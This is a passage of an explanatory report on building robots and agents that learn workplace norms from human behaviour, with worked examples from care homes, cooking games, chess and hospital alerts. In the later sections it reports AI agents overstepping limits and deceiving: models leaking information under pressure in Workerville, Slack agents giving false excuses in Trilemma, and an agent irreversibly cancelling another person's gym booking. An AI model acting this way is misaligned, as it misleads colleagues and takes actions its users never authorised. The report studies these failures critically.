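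Identifying a mistake takes one more step. The designer can tell staff that the cable is harmless and see whether they change their route. If they do, the detour was a mistake by their own standards. This test still assumes that people's informed choices show what they want better than their uninformed ones, but most people would accept that normative assumption.

### When the norm itself is dangerous

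A pattern can pass every test and still be one that the robot should not follow. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved were following standards that their organisation had developed, not knowingly breaking rules.

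A care home could develop such a norm about medicines. Suppose two staff are supposed to check each dose, but on busy evenings one of them starts signing for both, and nothing goes wrong. After a year everyone does it, even on quiet evenings, so the practice no longer depends on convenience. Colleagues sanction a new nurse who insists on the second check by sighing at her, and they recognise the practice well enough that anyone on the ward can explain it. A robot that learned the practice would be right to classify it as a norm.

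Such tests show only what a group expects. Judging whether the norm is a good one requires evidence from outside the group's practice, such as the original reason for the double check, the manufacturer's instructions, reports of near misses, and how other homes work. For anything that could cause serious harm, designers should use these sources to set the limits and not let the robot relax them because staff have. The robot can still record differences between the written procedure and what people do, which managers may not know about. Whether a departure leads to worse outcomes must be measured separately, and this matters most when the robot starts to flag people's decisions.

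Slow change makes this kind of norm hard to notice. If the damage a group tolerates grows by 5% a month, it more than triples in two years. A robot that retrains every month and compares the result only with the previous month's will never measure more than a 5% change. Designers should keep the first version of each learned rule and compare new versions with that as well.

### Noticing that a rule has changed

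Many changes are harmless, and the robot should follow them. For example, the residents may lose interest in afternoon television and stop minding who walks past it. If the robot kept taking the long way, it would only be slow, which is less serious than giving offence by missing a new prohibition.

A designer can detect a change by keeping a running score that compares the old rate of crossing with a plausible new one. Factories have long used this method, called the cumulative sum chart, to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Suppose staff used to cross on 3% of trips, and the designer wants to know if the rate rises to 30%.

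1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each crossing adds ln(0.30/0.03), or about 2.3.
3. Each detour subtracts about 0.33, which is −ln(0.70/0.97), but the score never falls below zero.
4. When the score reaches 5, the robot reports a possible change.

Three crossings with no more than five detours between them are enough to reach the threshold of 5. If staff have started crossing on 30% of trips, the robot will detect the change after about a dozen trips on average. If nothing has changed, it will raise a false alarm less than once in 1,000 trips. A lower threshold would detect changes sooner but raise more false alarms.

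An alarm shows that behaviour has changed, but the norm may still be the same. The television may have been broken all week, or new agency staff may not know the rule. The designer should next look at how residents react. If crossings have increased and residents object as often as before, the norm is still in force and people are breaking it more. If crossings have increased but residents have stopped objecting, the norm has probably gone. They may also have given up complaining, so it is worth asking them.

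Relearning from all the recordings would then be too slow. If the robot has 1,000 old trips with 3% crossings and 100 new ones with 30%, the average is only 5.5%. The usual remedy is to give older trips less weight. If each trip counts for 2% less than the one after it, the estimate after the same 100 new trips is about 26%. But at this rate the robot will also forget rules that seldom come up, such as where to stand during a fire drill. Designers should therefore let a rule fade only when there is recent evidence against it.

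After a change, the people the robot learns from are learning too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which an observer tries to infer the goal of one person who starts out doing a task badly and improves. The paper proves that some methods are guaranteed to work under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. In the first weeks of a new rule, a robot should therefore give less weight to what staff do and more to corrections and to what staff say the rule is.

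Some predictable changes, such as a new manager, a refurbished room, several new residents or new equipment, are reason enough to check the robot's rules with staff without waiting for an alarm. The robot's own arrival is another such change. Until someone confirms the new rule, the robot should obey both the old and new versions wherever it can, and ask when they conflict.

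## Using the model to act as people do

A care home that trusts its robot's model of the staff can let the robot act on it, for example by laying tables with a carer before lunch. Suppose a robot that works in whatever order is quickest lays 30 places in ten minutes, while one that goes round the room as the staff do lays 25. The carer lays 20 places beside the second robot because she can tell which table it will do next. Beside the first she lays only 12, since she keeps waiting for it or reaching for the same forks. She and the slower robot therefore lay 45 places together, three more than she and the faster one.

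*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) found a similar effect in versions of chess where a strong program teams up with a weaker partner. Programs built to suit such partners did better in these games than a leading superhuman engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess. The weaker partners were also programs, so the result may not carry over to people.

### Learning to cook with people

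By 2019, programs that practised against copies of themselves had beaten experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that this kind of practice would not produce good partners. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In their example, the program would score 3 against the opponent's best move, but it scores 7 when the opponent chooses a worse one. In a game with a shared score, the program makes the move that would earn 8 if the person also chose the best move, but the person does something else and both get 1.

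The researchers tested this in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about two cooks in one kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points. The researchers used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks easily collide and one where passing onions over a counter helps.

1. Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each kitchen.
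2. They trained a model of a human cook on half of the recordings by behavioural cloning, and a second model on the other half to stand in for a person in tests.
3. They trained one agent with a copy of itself, one with a population of other agents, and one with the first cloned cook.
4. They tested these agents with the stand-in and then with 60 people recruited online. Each person played with only one kind of agent.

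With real people, the agent that had practised with the cloned cook beat the other two in three kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the remaining two. The gap was wider with the stand-in. When the cloned cook itself played with the stand-in, it generally scored higher than the agents that had never practised with a human model but lower than the one that had, so it was more useful as a practice partner than as a player.

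The agents trained without human data had rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the other one. In another they acted as if everyone would move round the room in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the cloned cook could lead or follow. People also learned to step out of these agents' way, which may be why the differences were smaller with people than with the stand-in.

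Practice with any erratic partner might have helped as much as practice with a human-like one. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because practice with a varied population had not solved the problem, but they could not rule it out.

Later researchers tried to widen the range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a pool of skilled partners adds onions anyway and ruins the soup. The paper recommends that the pool also include partners whose preferences earn fewer points. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people. In one kitchen, only CoMeDi, an agent designed to handle many conventions, beat the average score of people playing with an expert human (p = 0.045). With four agents in the test, one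 result that close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 could easily be luck.

The game is still a common test. *CooT* (2025) had people play with seven agents in each of three kitchens. *BCR-DRL* (2024) used the cloned cooks from 2019 as test partners, but an agent can do well with them by fitting a few old recordings.

### Playing chess like a person

Weakening a strong chess program does not make it play like a weak person. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, showed this with games from Lichess, a free chess website. They limited how far ahead Stockfish, a leading engine, could look, and counted how often it chose the move a person had played. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones.

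Their program, Maia, uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero but learns to predict the next human move. They trained nine versions on 12 million games each, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. The average rating on the site was 1525. The best Maia matched 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46.0% for the best version of Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and 41.1% for the best Stockfish. Each Maia was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Maia also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did. Letting Maia search ahead lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

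*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with a single network that takes the player's level as an input and, according to *Playing Dumb* (2026), distinguishes 11 levels. *Chessformer* (2026) presents the design behind Maia-3, which *Matilda* (2026) calls the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

Predicting one particular person is harder. According to *Matilda*, an earlier method improved the match by 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 games from that player. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs only about 20, but it starts from a model that has already learned from a huge number of other people's games. Needing so few examples could help in workplaces, where nobody will record thousands of examples of one person's behaviour, though care homes have no similar collection of other people's behaviour to start from.

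### One task, many partners

A robot that starts work with a new carer should not have to relearn how to carry a tray because this carer likes to take it from the left. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, keep the two kinds of knowledge apart. Their agent has one neural network for the task and another for each partner, and multiplies their outputs:

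π_i(a | s) = g_task(a | s) × g_i(a | z) / Z_i

Here π_i is the agent's policy with partner i, z is a summary of the situation that the task network passes to the partner network, and Z_i makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training pushes the task network towards the agent's average behaviour over all its partners. If only one action works, the agent takes it with every partner, so the average concentrates on that action. If several work equally well, the average is spread over them, and the choice among them depends on the partner network.

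Suppose a robot can hand over a tray on either side without affecting the task, so the task network gives each side a probability of 0.5. The partner network for a carer, Anna, gives the left 0.9, and the robot hands her the tray on the left 90% of the time. At a table by the wall, only the right side is practical, and the task network gives it 0.98. Even if Anna's network gives the left 0.9 there, the robot chooses the right 84% of the time. When a new carer arrives, the robot keeps the task network and starts a new partner network.

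Shih and colleagues tested this on a game of choosing the same lever as a partner, a block-placing task, and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They report that their agents adapted quickly to new partners and could work with old partners on new tasks without practice. The method requires knowing who the partner is. Its underlying model also assumes that a partner's choices in different situations are independent, whereas Anna probably prefers the left in every room. The robot learns only the convention it shares with Anna, so it should not expect the same from her colleagues.

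### How imitation breaks down

Behavioural cloning has two well-known weaknesses. The first is that errors accumulate. The recordings cover only the situations that people got into, so a mistake can put the robot in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. The table gives the expected number of wrong steps for a robot with a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step.

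| Length of task (T) | Robot recovers at once | Robot never recovers | Worst-case bound, 0.01 × T² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 steps | 1 | 37 | 100 |

The bound grows with the square of the task's length, so a task ten times as long has a bound 100 times as high. At 100 steps the bound guarantees nothing, because a 100-step task cannot contain more than 100 wrong steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a study of how task length affects imitation, cites a proof that some methods can avoid this squared growth.

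Carroll and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. Their cloned cooks sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, and the researchers had to make them take a random action after three steps in the same place. They also suggest a more thorough remedy, which is to let the robot work, record how people act in the situations it gets into, and retrain it on those recordings as well.

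The second weakness is that a model may rely on the wrong cue. Imagine that carers always take the long way behind the armchairs to avoid blocking the television, and that they turn the tray sideways first because the gap is narrow. A network that learns from video could predict their route perfectly from the angle of the tray, without using the television as a cue. When the robot carries the tray, nobody has turned it sideways, so the network predicts the short way and the robot crosses in front of the residents.

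Testing the network on more recordings of carers would not reveal this, because the cue works in all of them. A designer can check by changing one thing at a time, such as the tray's angle while the television stays on, and seeing whether the prediction changes. Leaving out inputs that result from the person's decision also helps.

### Planning that stays close to human behaviour

An imitator can rarely do better than the people it learned from, while an agent that only maximises its score may be impossible to work with. A compromise is to let the agent plan but charge it for departing from what people do. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) uses this objective for a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages:

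expected value of π − λ × D_KL(π ∥ τ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and τ is a model of human play learned by behavioural cloning. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ, and λ sets the price of that difference. For a single choice between actions with known values, the best policy is

π(a | s) ∝ τ(a | s) × exp(value of a / λ)

Suppose people choose their usual action with probability 0.9 and another action with probability 0.1, and the usual action is worth 1 and the other is worth 2.

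| λ | Weight of the usual action | Weight of the other action | Chance of the usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × e¹ ≈ 2.4 | 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.7 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 × e⁴ ≈ 49 | 0.1 × e⁸ ≈ 298 | 14% |

With a very large λ, the agent would copy people's 90% rate, and with a very small λ, it would nearly always take the better action.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested this approach in chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy. The agents were more human-like than pure imitators and closer to human experts in strength. This seems to contradict the finding that searching ahead made Maia worse at predicting people. One possible reason is that the people being predicted in the 2021 paper were experts, who look further ahead than the players Maia learned from, but the searches may also have been tuned differently.

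*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) found that, as expected, lowering λ in Hanabi made the agent score more points but predict human moves less accurately. The researchers kept the same human model as the reference throughout training so that the agent would not drift from human conventions. Such drift is a real danger in Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that taught themselves to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, which no person would understand at once.

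The formula gives no special protection to norms. Staff cross in front of the television on 3% of trips, and crossing saves 10 seconds. If value is measured in seconds saved, a robot with λ = 10 would cross on about 8% of trips, and one with λ = 2 on 82%. A manager who lowered λ from 10 to 2 to serve tea faster would also make the robot break the rule on most trips. Designers should impose norms as separate constraints and use λ only to choose among the actions that remain.

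### A pedestrian and a car

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares imitation with stating norms explicitly. In the study's game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both want to get through a crossing first. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to pass gets 50 more. If they collide, the car's player ends on −100 and the pedestrian's on −150. A round lasts about six seconds.

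The researchers collected 3,456 rounds played by pairs drawn from 96 people. They sorted the rounds without a collision by the two players' combined score and put those with a collision in a separate category. They then compared the good rounds with the bad and arrived at three principles.

*Outcome predictability* means that it becomes clear early who will go first. A neural network estimates the chances that the pedestrian goes first, that the car goes first, or that they collide. The researchers use the entropy of these estimates to measure how uncertain the outcome is. Entropy is 1.58 bits when all three outcomes are equally likely and 0.16 bits when their chances are 98%, 1% and 1%. In good rounds, the entropy fell quickly.

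*Value alignment* means that one player claims priority and the other yields. The researchers give each player an angle from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In good rounds, the two angles soon added up to about 90°. The researchers calculate the angles only from speeds and distances, so a player who slows down out of confusion also counts as altruistic.

*Advantage awareness* means that a player who starts closer or faster usually goes first. When neither player had an advantage, the car tended to go first, perhaps because its player had less to lose in a collision.

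Yang and colleagues then put language models in place of one player for two seconds at a time, against recordings of the other. Given only a description of the game, three of the five models raised the estimated collision risk without becoming more likely to go first. When the prompt also contained the three principles, these models had a lower estimated collision risk than people and were about as likely to go first.

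Language models were too slow for live play, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to reproduce the decisions that one such model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under four prompts. They tested these networks with 24 new people, who each played 72 rounds. The table compares the network based on the three principles with the alternatives. The total score is the sum of both players' scores.

| Compared with | Total score | The agent's own score |
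|---|---|---|
| A description of the game only | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| A prompt to work out the other player's intention first | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| A prompt to put avoiding collisions first | 12% higher | 11% higher |
| Pairs of people in the first experiment | 43% higher | 24% higher |

The gain over human pairs is large, but most of it does not require the three principles. Going by the figures, the prompt to avoid collisions, a single simple instruction, beat the human pairs by about 28%. Scores in this game depend heavily on collisions, since one collision gives a total of −250 and the best possible round gives 150. The researchers also paid participants in the first experiment by their final rank, which gave them a reason to compete. Human pairs paid for their joint score might have been harder to beat.

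The principles are partly a product of the scoring. Yang and colleagues defined good coordination as a high combined score, identified what was associated with it, and then used the score to measure whether the principles helped. A pair might therefore count as well coordinated even if one person always had to give way to an aggressively driven car. The researchers did not report whether people found the agent considerate, which is closer to what a norm is about.

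Yang and colleagues trained four networks to imitate people, using the recordings. One learned from only the best rounds and the others from progressively wider selections. In 1,000 games per pairing, none matched the agent with the three principles. The network trained on only the best rounds did worst, and the researchers think this is because it never learned to recover from a bad start. If so, this is another case of the first weakness of behavioural cloning, and it suggests that designers should keep recordings of awkward encounters that people managed to put right.

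Yang and colleagues conclude that a machine cannot recover the logic of human coordination by imitating what people do. Their evidence does not establish this, because the imitators played only against other agents, and people might have found them easier to deal with than those agents did. The researchers also found the principles themselves and wrote them into the prompt, so the experiment is better evidence that telling a machine the norms helps than that a machine can learn them.

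### Copied bias and bad local custom

A model that imitates people learns their faults along with their skills. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) warn that flawed demonstrators can introduce bias and errors into the data, and that the model may then repeat them, particularly in unusual cases.

A robot that copies people can even be more biased than they are. If staff serve talkative residents first on 70% of tea rounds, a robot that always takes the most probable action will do so on every round. Choosing at random with the learned probabilities would reduce this to 70%, which is still unfair to the quiet residents. Before the robot starts work, the home should check the recordings for differences in how staff treat residents. Where there is no good reason for a difference, it should set a rule, such as rotating the order. Chrysomallis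 and Chalkiadakis also describe methods that reduce a demonstrator's influence where the data seem unreliable.

Bad customs can influence an agent after training too. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models 210 simulated work tasks and varied three influences. The user could press for results before any approval, other agents could treat shortcuts as normal, and the model's memory could contain grudges or bad precedents. Models disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three.

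These combined figures do not show how much was due to the other agents alone, and in the simulation those agents urged the model to break rules as well as breaking them themselves. Still, a model that gives way this often should not have the power to do serious harm. As with the normalisation of deviance, the limits have to come from outside the group. If the robot does not need to read residents' medical files, the home should block its access, so that no custom among the staff can lead it to read them.

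### Norms that do not suit a machine

Some norms make sense only because the people who follow them are human. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, point out that AI systems do not get tired and probably have no conscious experience. The company that provides the system is also a third party in the relationship. The argument is philosophical and draws on psychology, so it identifies where problems may arise but does not measure how common they are.

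A carer who covers a colleague's shift can expect the favour back. A robot that learned this norm might keep an account of favours, although it needs no rest. Staff can be friendly at any hour because they eventually go home, but a robot that copied them would be available all night, and a lonely resident could develop the kind of unhealthy dependence that Earp and colleagues warn about. When a resident confides in a carer, both understand that it stays between them, but a robot's maker may be able to read what the robot records.

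Suitable behaviour also depends on the machine's role. In an example from Earp and colleagues, a user tells a chatbot that they are lonely and depressed, and it refuses to discuss this and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This would be acceptable from a maths tutor but not from an app that screens people for mental health problems. Likewise, Maia's blunders are useful in a practice opponent but would be a defect in a coach.

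A designer can ask staff what each learned norm is for. If the reason is tiredness, embarrassment or mutual favours, the norm probably should not apply to the robot. If the norm protects residents, it should apply, and the robot may need a stricter version.

### Colleagues who don't know who is acting

A machine becomes harder to recognise as it gets better at imitating people. In Yang and colleagues' live test, the 24 participants believed they were sometimes playing with each other, but every opponent was an agent. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the participants had suspected this.

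The researchers hid this because people may behave differently when they know they are dealing with AI. Their results therefore apply to people who think they are facing a person. At a real crossing, a pedestrian can often see that a car has no driver, and might step out more boldly because they expect it to stop. A product test should tell participants what they are dealing with, even if the scores are lower.

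A robot that copies human behaviour can also mislead people outside experiments. A carer who sees a colleague hesitate at a door assumes that the colleague has noticed something. If a robot hesitates only because people in the recordings did, the carer will wrongly assume the same of the robot. This is easy to correct when the robot is in the room, because everyone can see that it is a robot. In shared documents, calendars and chats, people see only a name, so each action by an agent needs a visible label.

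### Messages in an employee's name

The label matters most when an agent uses a person's own account. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents run four employees' accounts on Slack, a workplace chat service, and have to divide up the work. Alice and Carol must take different tasks, one of which involves working with Bob. Both women have told friends in confidence that they want to avoid him because he has harassed people. The employees' only instructions to their agents are to handle the planning and not to wait for approval. A separate agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking for concrete reasons.

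An agent that tries to keep its employee away from Bob can reveal the secret, give a misleading reason, or refuse to explain. It can also give up and accept the task with Bob. Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Although nobody had told them to deceive, 107 of these gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that their employee was better suited to the other task. In most runs, the agents had still not divided the work by the end because neither gave way.

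When the prompt did not mention confidentiality, 71% of agents revealed the preference. The share fell to 29% with a general instruction to keep it confidential and to 1% with a strong and specific one.

The researchers deliberately made the decision hard to avoid by telling the agents not to hand it to anyone else and removing the one colleague who could have stepped in. In this setup 79% misled others, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary offices. But people do get asked for reasons they would rather not give, and a colleague who later learns that the excuse was false will blame Alice, whose name is on the message.

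Taraz and colleagues also cite a real case from August 2026 in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation, which the user had not asked for and the agent could not undo.

Employers can have Alice's agent post from its own account, marked as acting for her. They can state in its instructions that "Alice would prefer the other task and I can't say more" is an acceptable answer, and tell whoever chairs the meeting to accept it. Alice should also approve anything that cannot be undone and any factual claim about her that she has not already made, though this takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. An agent trained on employees' own messages needs these limits just as much, because people also make up polite excuses.

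### When people start to copy the machine

People adapt to machines that imitate them. In Carroll and colleagues' kitchen games, the players learned which way the inflexible agents would go and kept out of their way. If someone had recorded those games and trained a new model on them, the agents' fixed route would have looked like a human custom.

A robot that copies the most common behaviour can turn an arbitrary habit into a norm. Suppose 60% of the staff's tea rounds go clockwise, for no particular reason. The robot does 30% of all rounds and always goes in the most common direction, so 72% of all rounds are now clockwise. If staff gradually copy what they see, 72% of their own rounds will be clockwise too, which brings the overall share to 80%. After five such steps it is 93%. By then, staff may well frown at a new carer who goes the other way. Over-imitation would speed this up, because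 the robot would copy many habits that nobody enforces.

Real staff might not follow the robot so readily, and in this example doing so would cause little harm. The harm would be greater if the habit were to answer some residents' bells last.

Removing the robot's own rounds from the training data helps only until the staff's habits change. A better approach is to stop the robot from exaggerating those habits. If it went clockwise on 60% of its rounds, as staff originally did, the overall share would stay at 60%. The home should not rely on old habits returning by themselves, since the people in Treiman and colleagues' experiments kept their new behaviour afterwards. It should keep recordings from before the robot arrived and, if possible, leave one wing without a robot for comparison. If rounds in the two wings start to differ, managers can ask the staff whether they meant to change anything.

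## Using the model to flag questionable decisions

A care home that doesn't want a robot to act on a model of its staff can still use the model to check their decisions. For example, a program could read the medicine records and care notes and show a warning, or flag, when a decision looks wrong. The carer could then change the decision or carry on. How useful this is depends on what the program counts as wrong.

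### Three standards

A program can flag a decision because few people would make it, because it seems to break one of the group's rules, or because another decision would probably turn out better. For an action a in situation s, the scores are:

departure from usual practice = 1 − P(a | s)

breach of an inferred rule = P(the rule exists) × P(a breaks it in s)

worse expected outcome = E[harm | s, a] − E[harm | s, best available action]

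The program needs only records of what people did to score departures. It needs a candidate rule and a probability for that rule to score breaches. To score outcomes, it needs information about what happened to residents afterwards and what would have happened if the carer had decided differently.

Suppose staff give 98% of evening doses before supper, and the program assigns a 90% probability that a rule requires this. A dose given after supper then scores 0.98 for departing from usual practice and 0.90 for breaking a rule. But if 6% of early doses cause an upset stomach and only 4% of late ones do, the late dose scores zero for worse outcomes, and the practice to question is giving doses before supper.

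| Decision | Unusual? | Breaks an inferred rule? | Worse expected outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving tea anticlockwise when most carers go clockwise | Yes | No | No |
| Talking loudly outside bedrooms at night, which many carers do and others hush | No | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Taking Mrs Jones's armchair while she is in the room | Yes | Yes | Only if the home counts her annoyance |
| Crossing in front of the television to catch a falling resident | Yes | Yes, unless the rule has an exception | No |
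| Signing for both medicine checks, as everyone on the ward now does | No | No | Yes |

Departure scores are also hard to compare between decisions. If carers use 20 harmless ways of folding a blanket equally often, each way has a probability of 5% and a score of 0.95. A single threshold for all decisions would then produce many warnings about harmless choices.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Most decisions are sound, so even an accurate program can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose staff make 10,000 decisions, of which 2% are errors. A program that catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of sound decisions will flag 160 errors and 490 sound decisions, so only about a quarter of its flags are right.

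| Errors among decisions | Sound decisions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 2% | 1% | 160 | 98 | 62% |
| 10% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 16 | 499 | 3% |

Whether 25% is good enough depends on how serious the errors are. If checking a flag takes two minutes, the 650 flags take about 22 hours, or eight minutes for each error found. That time is worth spending to catch an overdose, but not a badly set dinner table. The figures also suggest that a program could be improved by flagging fewer sound decisions or by watching only the kinds of decision that often go wrong.

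### Unusual orders in hospitals

Much of the evidence on flags comes from medicine, because hospitals record decisions in detail. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2013) tested the first standard on patients recovering from heart surgery.

1. They described each patient every morning by test results, medicines and procedures so far.
2. For each medicine and laboratory test, a model learned from 2,878 earlier patients how likely doctors were to order it for such a patient in the next 24 hours.
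3. The program applied these models to 1,608 later patients and gave each decision a score of 1 − P(a | s).
4. It calculated the score again a day later and kept the lower of the two, so that an alert required the decision to look unusual on both days.

Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 of the alerts, with three doctors assessing each one. At least two of the three found the alert useful in 121 cases (55%). This share rose from 25% for the weakest alerts to 66% for the strongest. It was also higher for alerts about missing laboratory tests (66%) than for alerts about missing medicines (40%).

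One useful alert concerned a patient who had been taking a thyroid medicine before surgery. The hospital ordered a week's supply, and nobody renewed the order when the patient stayed longer. In one false alert, the program recommended continuing heparin, which prevents clotting, for a patient who had gone back to surgery because of bleeding. Following that advice could have been dangerous. The bleeding appeared only in the doctors' written notes, which the program could not read.

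The figure of 55% is encouraging, but it probably overstates what a hospital would get, because the researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates and favoured high scores. Pairs of reviewers gave the same answer only 59% to 80% of the time. The reviewers saw only decisions that the program had flagged, so the study cannot show how many errors the program missed. Hauskrecht and colleagues also compare their results with other systems, where doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, but an overridden alert is not necessarily a false alarm, since a tired doctor may override a useful one. *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* reports a similar result, with 52% of 400 intensive care alerts judged correct.

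Schiff, Volk and colleagues evaluated a commercial program that screens prescriptions in the same way. It produced 15,693 alerts from the records of 747,985 patients, and the researchers checked 300 of these against the patients' charts. AHRQ PSNet's *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system*, a summary by a US health agency, reports that about 75% of the checked alerts identified possible medication errors. But *Better medicine through machine learning* reports that three-quarters of the alerts were valid and that 75% of those valid alerts were clinically useful. That would mean about 56% of all the alerts were useful, which is close to the figure from heart surgery.

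*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a collection of case studies, describes later use of the program, called MedAware. At Sheba Medical Center in Israel, it produced nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older system of written rules. The alerts were five times more relevant and led to over eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If this last figure means changes per alert, MedAware led to only about a twelfth as many changes in total as the old system. Fewer interruptions are a gain, but a hospital should also check which errors the old alerts caught that the new ones miss.

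### Chess errors against perfect play

A program can apply the third standard only if it can determine which decision was best. It can do this for chess endings with six pieces or fewer, because computers have worked out the result of perfect play from every such position and stored the results in tables called tablebases.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used these tables to find blunders, defined as moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data included 24.6 million positions from amateur games online and 880,000 from games between the world's strongest players.

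They measured the danger of a position by its blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. A simple formula roughly fits how often people go wrong:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players.

| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Top players |
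|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

On these figures, a top player in a very dangerous position blunders more often than an amateur in a moderately dangerous one. The researchers then had a program predict blunders in a set of positions where half the players had blundered. Given only information about the position, it was right 75% of the time. Adding the players' ratings and remaining time made no difference. Ratings alone gave 55% and time alone 53%, barely better than guessing.

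For a care home, this suggests concentrating checks on difficult decisions, such as choosing between two medicines in similar packets, rather than on particular staff. Experienced staff should not be exempt, since stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones in a few common positions, although Anderson and colleagues could not explain why. The 75% figure would not apply directly to a workplace, because far fewer than half of decisions there are errors.

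Perfect play is also a strange standard for judging people. Two chess moves may both lead to a draw in theory, but one may be much harder for the opponent to answer. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) examines positions that a chess engine rates as equal but that favour one side in human games. Similarly, a medicine that works best when taken four times a day may be the wrong choice for a resident who forgets half the doses. An outcome model should therefore predict what happens when ordinary people carry out the rest of the plan.

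Chess also shows how much the first and third standards can differ. Maia, the program that predicts human moves, would classify a common blunder as normal and a brilliant move as suspicious.

### Outcomes that nobody observed

Outside chess, people usually learn how a decision turned out only for the option they chose. Suppose 100 residents have a fever, and carers send laboratory samples from only the 40 who look ill. Twenty of those 40 residents have an infection. A program that uses only the residents' temperatures will predict that half of the other 60 are infected too, and will report 30 missed infections. But carers left those 60 untested because they looked well, and perhaps only three have an infection. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

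In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied heart attack diagnosis using 246,265 emergency visits to a large US hospital. They trained a program on one group of patients to predict who would test positive for a blocked artery, then compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about other patients.

Unnecessary tests were fairly easy to find, because every tested patient had a result. Among the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1% tested positive, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million for each year of life gained. The average for all tests was under $90,000, which looks acceptable and would have hidden how poor the value of these low-risk tests was.

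Missed tests were harder to identify. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk fifth (the researchers set the cut-offs using tested patients). If the program's predictions were taken literally, testing the remaining high-risk patients would have produced 2,738 more positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. The doctors had seen the patients and their electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients.

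They therefore looked at serious heart problems and deaths in the next 30 days, which they could observe whether or not a doctor had ordered a test. Guidelines recommend considering a test when this risk is above 2%. In the two highest-risk tenths, 8.3% of untested patients had such an event. Some doctors might have recognised the risk but thought the patient too frail for treatment. But the rate was still 4.3% among high-risk patients who had not even had an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

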